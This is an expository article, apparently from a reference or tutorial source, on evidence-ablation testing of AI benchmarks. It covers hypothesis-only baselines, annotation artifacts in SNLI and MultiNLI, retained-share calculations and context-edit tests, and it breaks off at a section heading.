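# Evidence-ablation testing: finding tasks that can be answered without their supplied context

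## What removing the evidence measures

Evidence ablation checks whether tasks in tests of AI systems can be answered without the evidence supplied with them. In many of these tests, or benchmarks, each task comes with evidence such as a passage to read, a picture to look at, or a code repository to repair. Some tasks can be answered without this evidence, even though the designers meant it to be necessary and people who read the scores take a right answer as a sign that the system used it. For example, one item for vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, pairs a picture with the question "What is the capital of Nebraska?" A model can answer "Lincoln" from its knowledge of geography, without the picture. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), a study of six vision-language benchmarks, suggests asking instead for the capital of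 the area highlighted in the picture, so that the model needs both the picture and its knowledge of geography.

To find out how common such items are, researchers remove the evidence from every item in a benchmark and measure how much of the score remains. Evidence here means the part of the input that the intended reasoning needs. A model that gets only part of each input is called a partial-input baseline and is usually named after the part it gets. A question-only model gets the question without the passage, and a choices-only model gets only the answer options. A hypothesis-only model has to judge the logical relation between two sentences but gets only the second. The method became well known in this setting. A blind model answers questions about a picture or video without receiving it. A full-input model gets everything.

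### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give a four-step recipe, in which the researcher always trains a new model. Many later studies query an existing model instead, and the resulting score means little without something to compare it with. So the full procedure is:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Reduce every example to that part.
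3. Train a new model on the reduced training examples, or take an existing model as it stands.
4. Score the model on the reduced test examples.
5. Compare the score with the chance level and with the score of a full-input model.

Testers can delete text, but some models require an input in place of the image. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, used zeros, which kept the architecture and the number of parameters the same. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tried both a plain gray canvas and no image, and their starting model scored 9.0% on geometry problems with the canvas and 6.8% without it. The gap is small, but it is a reason to report how the image was removed.

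The chance level is the accuracy of guessing or of always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A full-input model can easily beat it, which is why Thomason and colleagues wanted partial-input scores reported alongside it. In one dataset of questions about simulated houses, always giving the most common answer scored 19.8%, a model that saw only the question scored 48.8%, and the full-input model scored 64.0%. The most common answer overall is a poor guess for most questions, but particular questions have their own common answers. For example, half the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are grey.

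### Training a new model, or querying an existing one

The choice in step 3 determines what the score measures. A retrained ablation trains a new model on inputs without the evidence, so the score reflects the patterns a model can learn from the rest of the dataset. A test-time ablation instead withholds the evidence from an existing model, and the score reflects what that model had already learned.

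Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, compared the scores of a text-only language model (Qwen2-7B) before and after training on benchmark questions and answers. They split each test set into five parts, because most current benchmarks have no training set. They trained the model on four parts and scored it on the fifth, rotating until every question had a score, then subtracted the model's score before training. The scores below are the average probability that the model gave the right option or, for numerical answers, a measure of closeness.

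| Benchmark, without images | Before training | After training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about indoor videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice questions only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| MMStar (items picked because they need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (college-level exam questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench look equally safe, since the model does about as well as guessing on both. Training separates them. VSI-Bench builds its questions from templates, and the templates leave patterns that a model can learn from a few thousand examples. MMMU goes the other way. Training adds next to nothing there, yet GPT-4o, a far stronger model, got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right with no image. A designer who ran only the test-time ablation would have missed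 the trouble with VSI-Bench, and one who only retrained a small model would have missed the trouble with MMMU. (The MMMU null is not airtight. Counted by plain accuracy, training added 5.4 points, and a stronger model might find more.)

Models trained on questions from the same templates as a benchmark learn patterns that let them answer without the evidence. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions in the style of VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it.

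A low score is harder to interpret when the evidence is removed only at test time than when the model is also retrained without it. The model may fail because the information is missing or because the altered input is unlike anything in its training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the input in each photograph with a constant value. An image classifier that scored 76.7% on intact photographs dropped to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on photographs with the same damage scored 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliarity with the damaged images. Partly for this reason, *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026), an ablation study of language models that write mathematical conjectures,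 does not interpret its results causally.

Language models cope with missing text better than image classifiers cope with missing pixels, but they can fail by declining to answer. In the 2024 study of six benchmarks, the language model Qwen1.5-72B averaged 26.9% without pictures, and 43.6% after the researchers put two worked examples before each question. Without the examples, it scored 8.8% on one benchmark where random choice gives 24.3%, which suggests refusals or unreadable answers. The wording of the request also matters. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-5.1 questions about pictures with no picture and no comment, then sent them again with a note that the picture was missing and an instruction to guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. A test-time ablation therefore gives something like a lower bound on what the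 model could do without the evidence, and that bound depends on the prompt.

Retraining avoids most of this, but it produces a different model from the one whose score was in doubt. Evidence can also be removed in training and restored at the test. Ye and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems, rewarding right answers, once with the figures and once without. When tested with figures, the model trained with them gained 23.8 points over its starting accuracy, and the model trained without them gained 13.7. When tested without figures, each gained about 4 points. The second model needed the figures to answer, yet it had improved without seeing any in that training. So even if a score collapses when the figures are removed at the test, that doesn't prove training taught the model to use them.

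### An item, a dataset, a model

A score obtained without the evidence can support a claim about an item, a dataset or a model, and these claims are easy to confuse.

One correct answer is weak support for the claim that a model can answer an item without the evidence, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. The study of six benchmarks counted an item only when at least six of eight language models answered it correctly without the picture. In ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, 57.2% of items met that standard. Eight models guessing independently among four options would meet it on less than 1% of items. Some designers then delete the items they identify this way, which creates other problems.

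The claim about a dataset is that it contains a usable cue, which can be true even when no single item reveals its own answer. The bathtub question contains no information about this bathtub's color, and only someone who has seen many of the dataset's answers knows that grey is a good guess. Feng and colleagues stress that a person who inspects examples one at a time cannot catch such patterns, while a learning algorithm is designed to find them. They also built examples showing that a partial-input baseline can fail on a dataset that is still trivial to cheat on. A cue has to be usable by some model, and Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) make that explicit in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. They measure how much information about the answer a given family of models can extract from the input, for a whole dataset or a single item, and they change the input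 to see which parts carry that information.

The claim that a model ignores the evidence is the most damaging of the claims and the one that ablation supports least. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, offer a thought experiment. A person trained on examples that allow cheating has to cheat if the relevant context is hidden, but may well learn to do the task properly if given everything. How someone behaves without the evidence is therefore a poor guide to how they behave with it.

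A dataset can contain a shortcut that a given model barely uses. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives direct evidence of this from benchmarks in which a model, the judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In 310 of 311 runs from one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is almost always right, without using what the log says. Xu and Gao then added reasoning after the faulty step, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training, lost only 4 and 9 points, so the cue was nearly irrelevant to them. Judges that Xu and Gao had trained on the benchmark's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points, and some of these had relied almost entirely on the cue.

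### Where the right answers come from

If a model scores well without the evidence, its answers may have come from any of three sources, and the remedy depends on which one.

An artifact is a regularity left by the way people or programs made the dataset. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, a similar benchmark, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42. A carelessly worded question that gives away its own answer is also an artifact, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" The designer can fix artifacts by rebalancing the dataset or rewriting questions.

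General knowledge is what a model learned about the world from its training text. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?" A model can answer this roughly because refrigerators are usually about the same height, not because of labeling errors or patterns in the dataset.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in the training data. It is easy to confuse with general knowledge because both look like memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which deals with AI agents that search the web, stresses that ordinary pretraining can cover the facts a benchmark requires even if no benchmark item leaked, in which case the usual decontamination checks, such as a search for overlapping strings, find nothing.

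Separating these takes a second comparison. Brown and colleagues report scores before and after training on the dataset, which separates learnable artifacts from what the model already had. To avoid contamination, Asadi and colleagues built a text-only model for chest X-ray questions on a base model released a year before the benchmark. Comparing a vision-language model with the language model inside it is less reliable. The 2024 study reported suspected leakage of test items because the vision-language model Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points above its underlying language model. But that language model's score rose from 25.7% to 35.1% when it was given two worked examples. About half of the gap may therefore have come from readiness to answer in the right format, in which case leakage could explain only the rest.

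A low score is more informative here because it is evidence against all three sources at once. *SpecRead* (2026), a test of whether models understand hardware specifications, reports 22 of 60 questions answered correctly with the specification and 3 of 60 without it. Even so, the study draws no conclusion about contamination for the harder half of its question types. Some questions ask a model to notice an alteration in a published specification. A model that remembers the original could do this better, but only when it has the altered text to compare, so removing the specification would not reveal the advantage.

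### Chance level and retained share

To compare benchmarks, one needs a number that does not give credit for guessing. The retained share is the part of the full-input model's above-chance accuracy that survives removal of the evidence:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{accuracy without evidence} - \text{chance level}}{\text{full accuracy} - \text{chance level}}$$

If a model scores 80% on four-option questions with the evidence and 50% without it, the raw ratio of the two scores is 0.63. Guessing gives 25%, so the model is 55 points above chance with the evidence and 25 points above without it, and the retained share is 25/55, or 0.45. If the model could only guess without the evidence, the raw ratio would still be 0.31, but the retained share would be zero.

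Correcting for guessing can show that a model depends on the evidence much more than the raw ratio suggests. Ye and colleagues, who use the same formula, tested one model on two visual benchmarks and found raw ratios of 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, but retained shares of 0.27 and 0.66. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) applies the same rescaling to image classifiers that have lost one kind of visual feature. Asadi and colleagues report the raw ratio, so their finding that leading models keep 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images includes what the models would have got right by guessing. One of their six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions.

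The retained share depends on how chance is defined. Ye and colleagues define it as the accuracy of guessing at random among the options. If one option were right 40% of the time in the example above, always choosing it would score 40%, and using that as the chance level would lower the retained share from 0.45 to 0.25. The lower figure is fairer to the model, but it makes the dataset look better than it is, because a lopsided answer key is also an artifact and the subtraction hides it. It therefore makes sense to report the chance level beside the share. The share also becomes unstable when full accuracy is close to chance, because the denominator is then close to zero, and refusals can push the share below zero.

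The retained share is also subject to sampling error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 50% on 400 items, this is 2.5 points, so a 95% interval extends 4.9 points either way. The corresponding interval for the retained share of 0.45 is about 0.37 to 0.54, even if the other two numbers in the formula are exact.

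Both scores come from the same items, so the difference between them can be estimated more precisely. If the scores are treated as independent, the 30-point drop has a standard error of 3.2 points. Subtracting item by item lowers the error to 2.3 points if the model, when given the evidence, still gets right every item it got right without it. Shared evidence raises the standard error, because a model tends to get questions about the same passage right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error three times as large once he accounted for this. Removing the passage may change how strongly the results are correlated, so each ablation needs its own estimate of the correlation.

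## Language inference: labels predicted from the hypothesis alone

Evidence ablation became well known through natural language inference, a task in which a system gets a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the question open. Choosing the right label should require both sentences. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." The label is entailment if the premise has two boys swimming in the pool, contradiction if it has two women swimming there, and neutral if it has two girls playing basketball.

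On the largest language inference dataset of the time, a simple classifier could get two thirds of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, because of the way people had written the hypotheses.

### How crowd workers wrote SNLI

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. They showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a caption without its photo. Each worker wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses. About 2,500 workers contributed to the corpus, which has 570,152 pairs. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 430,000 pairs, follows the same procedure with premises from more varied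 sources, such as fiction, letters and telephone speech.

Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five labels agreed, so wrong labels are not the main problem. Each premise comes with one hypothesis for every label, so the premise alone carries no information about the label. But a worker wrote each hypothesis with one particular label in mind, and the design has no similar safeguard to keep the hypothesis from revealing that label.

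The instructions included an example based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The true caption was "There are animals outdoors," the uncertain one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick," and the false one said the pets were on a couch. A worker in a hurry can adapt almost any caption the same way, by making it more general, adding a purpose, or putting the subject somewhere else.

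### Early warnings

A similar case had already occurred in another task, the Story Cloze test, where a system reads the first four sentences of a story and picks the right ending from two. Its designers had the same person write both endings, so that differences between authors could not help, and checked that nine simple baselines scored near chance. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, still reached 72.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, with a linear classifier that never saw the story. The classifier used only the length of an ending and short sequences of words and characters. People write differently when they have to write something wrong, and the wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative words such as "hates."

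The best published system at the time scored about 74.7%, so the retained share was 0.91. The share was this high partly because the systems were weak. People score 100% on the test, and the share would be 0.45 if measured against their score.

For SNLI, the discovery was a by-product of a student course project at Stanford in 2016. In *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman trained classifiers on different combinations of inputs to see whether adding the photo would help. They expected about 33% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, but two classifiers reached 62.1% and 64.6%. The premise alone gave the expected 33%. Potts credits Keselman with the observation in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of slides for that course.

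### Two thirds of the labels without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier, to predict labels from the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a sentence as a loose collection of words and adjacent word pairs, so it captures little of the grammar. MultiNLI has a matched test set, from the same genres as the training data, and a mismatched one, from other genres. The table shows fastText's results alongside those of the best of three models that the researchers trained on the full input.

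| Test set | Chance level | Hypothesis only | Full input | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 0.63 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 0.41 |

For SNLI the calculation is

$$\frac{67.0 - 34.3}{86.5 - 34.3} = \frac{32.7}{52.2} \approx 0.63$$

More than three fifths of the best model's improvement over guessing was achievable without the premise. Sampling error has little effect on this share because the test set has almost 10,000 items. The choice of full-input model matters a little more, and using the weakest of the three gives a share of 0.65.

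The hypotheses show where the accuracy comes from. Gururangan and colleagues give these examples from SNLI, with one premise shortened here:

| Label | What the worker did | Hypothesis | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Generalized | People play frisbee outdoors. | Some men and boys are playing frisbee in a grassy area. |
| Neutral | Added a reason | They are huddled together because they are working together. | A group of female athletes are huddled together and excited. |
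| Neutral | Added a detail | A man is doing work on a black Amtrack train. | A middle-aged man works under the engine of a train on rail tracks. |
| Contradiction | Negated | Nobody wears a cap. | An older man in a red cap is painting the Golden Gate Bridge. |
| Contradiction | Swapped dogs for cats | Three cats race on a track. | Three dogs racing on racetrack. |

To find such patterns systematically, Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information:

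$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

This measure is high when word $w$ and label $l$ occur together more often than they would by chance. Heavy smoothing of the counts keeps very rare words from topping the list. "Outdoors," "animal" and "at least" point to entailment, while "tall," "first" and "because" point to neutral. "Nobody," "no" and "sleeping" point to contradiction. Saying that someone is sleeping is an easy way to contradict a caption because sleeping is incompatible with nearly any activity in a photo. Mentioning a cat is another easy way because so many of the photos show dogs.

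*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) independently reported the same weakness, using a simpler measure, the fraction of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. All 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping." Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine many of them to reach 67%. The hypothesis's length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven words or fewer, and half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral.

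Some of these patterns are part of ordinary English. Negation is a natural way to contradict someone, so a dataset with no link between negation and the contradiction label might look strange. Potts still counts the link as an artifact, arguing that one could assemble examples that pair negation with the other labels and that people would not find them confusing.

### The hard subset

If a classifier can get an item right without the premise, a full-input model's success on that item is weak evidence of inference. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split each test set into an "easy" subset, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" subset, which it got wrong. The hard subset is about a third of SNLI. The best full-input model, DIIN, scored 93.4% on easy SNLI items and 72.7% on hard ones, so about two thirds of its mistakes were on the hard subset. On matched MultiNLI,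 it scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones. The weakest model, DAM, scored 69.4% on the hard subset of SNLI and 55.8% on that of matched MultiNLI.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because the easy items may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences properly. For example, "Nobody wears a cap" plainly contradicts a caption about a man in a red cap. A model that used exactly the same cues as fastText, and nothing else, would get every hard item wrong. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it must have used something more, most likely the premise.

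Tsuchiya tested this more directly. He trained two neural networks on complete SNLI pairs, then replaced every word of the premise with an "unknown word" symbol when testing them. They still scored 54.1% and 48.6%. On easy and hard subsets that he had made with a different hypothesis-only classifier, the networks scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the easy one but only 33.7% and 34.7%, about chance, on the hard one. So the networks had learned the cues and used them when the premise was blank. Srikanth and Rudinger dispute whether networks also use the cues when they have a premise to read.

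The retained shares in this test-time ablation are 0.47 and 0.30, well below the 0.63 for a classifier trained for the purpose. Newer models show the same pattern. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), the language model RoBERTa received uninformative premises and scored 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing.

### Ten datasets

SNLI and MultiNLI were built the same way, so testing only those two cannot show whether their method of construction is what makes labels predictable from the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only neural network on ten datasets, grouped by how the pairs were made. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote the hypotheses. In "judged" datasets, hypotheses came from an automatic process and people only labeled the pairs. In "recast" datasets, a program converted data from another language task.

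| Construction | Dataset | Pairs | Chance level | Hypothesis only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% | +34.7 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI (matched, development set) | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% | +20.1 |
| Judged | SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% | +6.5 |
| Judged | JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% | +5.3 |
| Judged | SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| Judged | MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |
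| Judged | ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| Recast | SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% | +21.1 |
| Recast | FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% | +3.6 |
| Recast | DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The elicited datasets leak heavily, while the judged ones leak little or not at all. Leakage in the recast datasets ranges from zero to 21 points, which is one reason Poliak and colleagues decline to draw a general rule about how dataset construction affects leakage.

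The two leaky recast datasets also leak for different reasons. SPR asks about the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false). Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can answer these, and such general knowledge was enough to beat the best published result on SPR, 80.6%. FN+ tests paraphrases by swapping one word in the premise for another, and bad swaps often break the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations." In samples of 50 hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues checked, 88% of those the network correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed.

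The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, so they may contain cues that a network trained on a few thousand examples failed to learn. Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK, but his classifier answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test items, so it had learned almost nothing. He suggests that SICK is cleaner than SNLI because its sentences were produced by hand-made rules. The two datasets are a good comparison because they draw on the same photo captions, but SICK has 4,500 training pairs and SNLI has 550,000, so size could also explain the difference.

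DPR shows another limit. It tests which noun a pronoun refers to by replacing the pronoun with a candidate noun, so the hypothesis repeats nearly everything in the premise. A person can reject "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves" without reading the premise. The network's score of 50% therefore reflects its lack of commonsense knowledge at least as much as the design of the dataset.

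### Other ways of collecting pairs

A better test of the writing explanation would keep the amount of data similar and change only the procedure. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) came close in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. They had crowd workers write hypotheses in the MultiNLI manner. They also built datasets in which a program paired similar sentences, or paired an English sentence with a translation of its foreign counterpart, and workers only chose the label. A hypothesis-only model trained on just 2,750 MultiNLI pairs scored 52.8% on MultiNLI, so the cues don't take much data to learn. The same model scored 46.5% and 50.4% on the newly written datasets, and between 33% and 39% on the automatic ones, where always giving the most common label scores at least 40%. Hypothesis-only models trained on the automatic pairs didn't beat that baseline either. This is good evidence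 that the cues come mainly from having workers write the hypotheses.

The automatic pairs had a different flaw. A model could use the word overlap between premise and hypothesis to help predict the label without understanding either sentence, and no hypothesis-only model could detect this. In the test set of paired news sentences, the overlap was 69% for entailed hypotheses and 21% for the other labels, compared with 23% and about 14% in the written news pairs. The automatic pairs were also no better for training. Full-input models trained on the best automatic dataset averaged 53.8% over nine test sets, compared with 56.6% for the best newly written dataset.

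In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) still had annotators write the hypotheses, but changed the conditions. Annotators got a whole paragraph as the premise, a text box that already held a sentence to edit, or a second premise that the new sentence must not fit. Every change weakened the links between words and labels, and letting people edit a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. But data from the ordinary procedure worked best for preparing models for other language tasks, so a dataset can do better on this kind of check without being more useful for training.

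Writers for ANLI, another dataset from 2020, had an incentive to produce pairs that a baseline model gets wrong. Vania and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on other datasets, and these models scored about 33% on ANLI, which is chance. This result shows only that the cues in those other datasets don't carry over to ANLI.

A context edit changes the evidence so that the correct answer changes, while the rest of the input stays fixed, as in Tsuchiya's example of the swimming children. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) edits existing pairs this way and measures how often a model gets both the original and the edited version right. A hypothesis-only model scores zero on this measure because it must give the same answer to both versions. The full-input model scored 89.4% on the original items and 81.6% on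 the edited ones, but got both versions right only 63.5% of the time.

### Language models as writers and as test subjects

Researchers now often use language models to write inference data, and the labels in this data are easier to predict from the hypothesis alone than the labels in data written by people. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral a third of SNLI's training premises and the original SNLI instructions, with a small change to the output format. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human-written SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written versions.

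The models' hypotheses are more repetitive than those written by SNLI's 2,500 crowd workers. GPT-4 used "swimming" 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, which is enough to appear in about a third of all the contradictions it wrote. Mistral began so many entailed hypotheses with "There," as the example in its instructions does, that the word indicates entailment 99% of the time. A simple classifier using only ten words as features exceeded 60% accuracy on every machine-written dataset but barely beat chance on SNLI.

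Checking the labels by hand would not have caught this problem. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the GPT-4 labels they sampled, slightly more than for SNLI. The cues that reveal the label also resemble those in human-written hypotheses. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. All three models date from 2023, and the researchers did not filter their output, so newer models with some quality control may do better.

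Hypothesis-only models are also still used as tools. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one to capture the artifacts, as part of a method for making a full-input model rely on them less.

Researchers testing large language models often remove the premise without retraining the model. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter models had F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 77 to 88% with the premise and 21 to 29% without it. Because the lower scores are below 33.3%, the study concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. That conclusion is too strong, because the premise was removed only at test time and the models had no chance to learn the dataset's regularities. A sensible model with no premise might also answer "neutral" nearly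 every time. If F1 here is the average over three equally common labels, that strategy scores 16.7%, so a result below 33.3% is unsurprising. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on part of the dataset would be a fairer check.

Large language models can also ignore the premise for a reason that has little to do with how the dataset was written. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an "attestation bias," which McKenna and colleagues reported in 2023. A model with this bias tends to answer "entailment" when it judges the hypothesis to be true, whatever the premise says. Balancing the words across labels would not remove this cue, because it comes from the model's prior knowledge. The bias is most harmful when the model does not judge the premise to be true, and accuracy drops when the correct label conflicts with the model's judgment of the hypothesis.

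## What a high or low hypothesis-only score proves

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if its hypothesis-only score is near chance, because a shortcut may need words from both the premise and the hypothesis. If the score is high, full-input models trained on the dataset may still use the premise.

### Shortcuts that need both sentences

Feng and colleagues built altered versions of SNLI to show that a low hypothesis-only score guarantees little. In the simplest version, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment," once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction." A hypothesis-only model gets identical inputs with conflicting labels, so it can't beat chance, but a model that also gets the premise can answer every example correctly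 by copying it.

A premise-only model would expose this trick, so Feng and colleagues also built a version that hides the label from both halves of the input. The premise contains one of the code words A, C and E, and the hypothesis contains one of B, D and F. Together they determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
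| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once. If the nine pairs are equally common, someone who knows only one code word still faces three equally likely labels. The uncertainty about the label is $\log_2 3$ bits to begin with. One code word leaves it unchanged, and both together reduce it to zero. With $P$ for the premise's code word, $H$ for the hypothesis's and $Y$ for the label, the information about the label is:

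$$I(P;Y) = I(H;Y) = \log_2 3 - \log_2 3 = 0$$

$$I(P,H;Y) = \log_2 3 - 0 \approx 1.58 \text{ bits}$$

In the most extreme case, the dataset contains only these nine pairs. No partial-input model can beat chance on it, but a lookup table with nine entries gets every pair right.

Nobody would collect such a dataset, so Feng and colleagues also looked for this kind of shortcut in the real SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for BERT with the whole premise. The "hard" examples are the 29.9% that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, so the 4.5-point gain equals 15% of them. An example can therefore count as hard just because the baseline didn't see one word of the premise.

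In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera." The hypothesis-only model wrongly chose entailment. With the noun added, the most similar training examples described a child smiling at a camera, and the model correctly chose contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, but that claim is too strong for some of their cases. In another example, the noun "train" is weak evidence for the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys, so some of the 4.5 points may come from legitimate use of the premise. The word overlap in Vania and colleagues' automatically paired sentences is a clearer example of an artifact.

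### Editing the premise

A full-input model that ignored every premise could not outscore the best hypothesis-only model. RoBERTa scores 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences, so it must use the premise at least some of the time. It is unclear whether it still does so when the hypothesis contains a strong cue.

Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with context edits, which change the premise so that the cue in the hypothesis points to the wrong label. In one example, the hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox through a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the label is entailment. A model that relies on the hypothesis will still predict contradiction.

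They edited 600 examples, half from SNLI and half from δ-NLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, "He is browsing a menu" makes it less likely that a man in a restaurant is eating. In the δ-NLI examples, they edited only the hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger wanted examples likely to contain cues, so they chose from test items that either a partial-input RoBERTa model or a simple full-input word-counting classifier had labeled correctly. They sampled 50 SNLI items for each of the six possible label changes and 150 δ-NLI items for each direction. One of them wrote the edits, and the other labeled the edited items without seeing the old or intended label. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.78 on SNLI and 0.76 on δ-NLI, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how often the full-input RoBERTa model gave the new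 label on the SNLI edits.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The model averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items, compared with 91% on ordinary ones. On δ-NLI, it scored 75% and 76% for the two directions, compared with 82% on ordinary items. A model that ignored the edited text would repeat its old answers and get almost everything wrong. The word-counting classifier scored 16% and 24%, so simple word cues in the edits don't reveal the new labels, although its low score is partly due to how the items were selected.

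Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline shows that full-input models might be ignoring the context, but does not show that they are. Their results support this except when the label changed from neutral to entailment, where the model got only 21 of 50 right. With so few items, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 56%, which is still well below the other results. Neutral hypotheses often contain an added detail, which may push the model toward "neutral" strongly enough to override the premise. But the hypothesis follows only if the edited premise confirms every detail, so these edits may also be the hardest to write and judge.

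The result of such a test also depends on what else the edit changes, so a wrong answer after an edit is not always due to the cue. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared two sets of pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large, trained on MultiNLI, got 93.6% right on pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a set written to challenge models. Both sets test whether the model relies on word overlap, but HANS also requires it to handle constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as some uses of the passive. Similarly, the example of the girl on the ox also tests whether a model knows that the Sahara is a desert.

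### Random premises

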